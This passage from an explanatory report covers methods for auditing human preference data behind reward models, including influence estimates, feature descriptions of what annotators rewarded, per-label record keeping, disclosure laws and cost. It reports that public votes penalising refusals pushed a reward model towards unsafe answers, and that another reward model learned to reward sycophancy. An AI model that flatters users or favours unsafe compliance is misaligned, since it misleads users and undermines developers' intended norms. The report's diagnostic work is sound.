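Refitting the model without that choice lowers the gap by 0.0138, so the estimate is very accurate. For 20 choices of A, the estimates add up to 0.274, but refitting without them lowers the gap by 0.320. Influence estimates are designed for small changes and can be less accurate when a whole vendor's data is removed.

A large model has millions or billions of numbers to learn, so the stiffness becomes an enormous table that researchers can only approximate. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025), Min, Lee and colleagues made the approximation practical for reward models by compressing the data stored for each example. They looked for labels in Anthropic's 2022 helpfulness data that pushed a reward model towards long answers. When people reviewed the 100 labels estimated to have the most harmful influence, they judged 47 to be wrong,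 compared with 13 in a random sample of 100.

A developer could use this method to choose which labels annotators should recheck. But 38 of the flagged labels were correct and 15 were ties, so deleting them all would discard good data. The results also depend on the examples of good judgement that the researchers supply. Min and colleagues used pairs in which a concise answer had won. In a test with labels they had deliberately corrupted, the method ranked a corrupted label above a sound one about 80% of the time, but only 62% when the examples came from a different dataset.

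Researchers can check influence estimates by retraining. In one test, *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for influence-estimation methods, plants false facts in the training data, removes the ten examples ranked as most responsible for each, and retrains to see whether the model still repeats them. False facts are easier to trace than a norm because a few examples state the error explicitly. Blank and colleagues found that removing flagged examples may do little when the cause is spread across the dataset.

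### Describing what a dataset rewards

A developer can also ask what its annotators rewarded, before training a chatbot at all. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) used language models to turn preference data into written principles. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, developed a method that found over one and a half times as many statistically significant preferences. It has three steps:

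1. A sparse autoencoder, the kind of tool that found the "toxic persona" described earlier, learns 32 ways in which the two answers in a pair tend to differ.
2. A language model looks at examples of each difference and describes it in words, such as "uses emojis". The team keeps a description only if it predicts the difference in new pairs.
3. A statistical model estimates how much each difference raises or lowers an answer's chance of winning, after allowing for length.

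The team applied this method to seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. On average, the 32 features captured about two-thirds of what a full reward model could learn about people's choices. Some annotators had written explanations of their choices, and about 60% of these matched at least one feature the method had found in the pair, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

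Annotators in different datasets preferred different behavior. On LMArena, the public voting site formerly called Chatbot Arena, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In Anthropic's data, complying with a violent or illegal request lowered that chance by 14 points. Reddit users liked jokes and informal language, which Anthropic's annotators disliked. A developer that pools such datasets may be training on contradictory norms.

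The method also shows what a model can't learn from a dataset. If both answers to the sertraline question refer the user to the prescriber, no annotator can express a preference for a tapering schedule. Two projects, PRISM and Community Alignment, gave people the same instruction to have conversations about values. PRISM took answers from 21 models, which differed mainly in tone and in whether they engaged with the question. Community Alignment asked one model for four answers with diverse values, which differed more in content.

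These descriptions are correlations, and they can mislead. In Community Alignment, answers that mentioned environmental sustainability had a 34-point lower chance of winning. The annotators probably weren't hostile to the subject, since three-quarters described themselves as centrist or left-leaning, but it was usually irrelevant to the question. A reward model could still learn to penalise it when it is relevant.

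Movva and colleagues tested one correlation by reversing the labels on the 1,000 LMArena pairs that most clearly showed a preference against refusing, then retraining a reward model. Its score on safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, with no clear loss elsewhere. Guessing would score 25%. They didn't train a chatbot with the reward model, but the result shows that a small set of public votes had led it to prefer unsafe answers.

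A description of the labels can also reveal some that contradict the written principles. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a model made preference judgements following Anthropic's constitution, which discourages sycophancy. A reward model built from readable criteria still learned from those judgements to give sycophancy a positive weight.

### What developers need to record

None of these tests can separate vendors, guidelines or batches unless someone recorded them when the labels were made.

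| Record kept with each label | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Annotator pool, and a code for each person | Removing one group's data, or comparing individuals |
| Guideline version | Separating new instructions from new people |
| Date and time | Finding drift during a shift or between batches |
| Version of the model that wrote the answers | Separating better answers from changed standards |
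| Individual labels before aggregation | Applying a different voting rule |
| AI assistance, including any draft shown | Comparing assisted with unassisted labels |

According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, preference datasets available for analysis typically include the prompts, answers and choices, and often the times, but don't reliably identify annotators. Records of the annotators' workload and previous tasks are usually missing.

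Even a simple code identifying each annotator is useful. MultiPref, a public dataset, has codes for 227 annotators. *RE-PO* (2025) used them to estimate each person's reliability and give less weight to unreliable labels, which raised one trained model's win rate on a standard test from 39% to 44%. Movva and colleagues used the codes in the Community Alignment dataset to estimate that 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs to bulleted lists, a minority that anonymous majority votes would have hidden because the group as a whole strongly preferred lists.

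If one vendor gets the difficult prompts and another gets the easy ones, even complete records of who labelled what won't show whether the people or the prompts caused a difference. Sending the same few hundred randomly chosen items to every vendor would help. Repeating some of them later, as Ghafouri and colleagues recommend, would also test whether each annotator is consistent.

### Documentation standards and disclosure laws

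Researchers have already proposed standards for documenting datasets. In datasheets, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018, a dataset's creators record who collected the data, how those people were paid and whether the raw data still exist. CrowdWorkSheets, which Mark Díaz and colleagues proposed in 2022, concentrate on annotation, including how the creators designed the task and chose annotators, and how individual judgements relate to the final labels. Both describe a dataset as a whole, so a developer planning a removal test would also need the details for each label.

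Disclosure laws require much less. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training, and the official template organises it mainly by source, such as web pages, licensed datasets, user data and synthetic data. California's AB 2013, passed in 2024, requires a high-level summary of the datasets behind a generative AI system, including the types of labels in any labelled datasets. But neither law requires the public summary to include who the annotators were, what guidelines they followed or how often they disagreed, so a developer could comply with both and outsiders still couldn't tell what the annotators contributed.

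### Privacy, trade secrets and cost

Detailed records could reveal who the annotators are. Country, profession and first language might be enough to identify, for example, the only Welsh-speaking cardiologist on a project. Developers can replace names with random codes, store the key separately and publish figures only for large groups. These steps reduce the risk but don't remove it. The theft from Mercor allegedly included annotators' personal details. A developer should therefore collect data only on the traits it intends to test.

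Companies may also regard preference data as intellectual property that gives them an advantage, as Chalkidis notes. That is a good reason to withhold the data, but a weaker reason to withhold test results. A developer could report that removing data from "vendor B" lowered refusals by 3 points, with a standard error of 1.8, without naming the vendor or releasing any labels. The developer could still publish only flattering results, so an outside auditor should have access to the records and a list of tests fixed in advance.

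Cost is the most serious objection. Developers already reduce it by testing data on smaller models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes short training runs in which half the data comes from an established mixture and half from the source being tested. These runs test midtraining data, but a developer could test a vendor's annotations in a similar way.

The results may not hold for a larger model, because the most influential examples can vary with model size. A sensible compromise is to use descriptions and small runs to find likely effects, then do repeated full-size runs only where the answer would change an important decision, such as whether to keep a vendor whose labels seem to make the model refuse medical questions.
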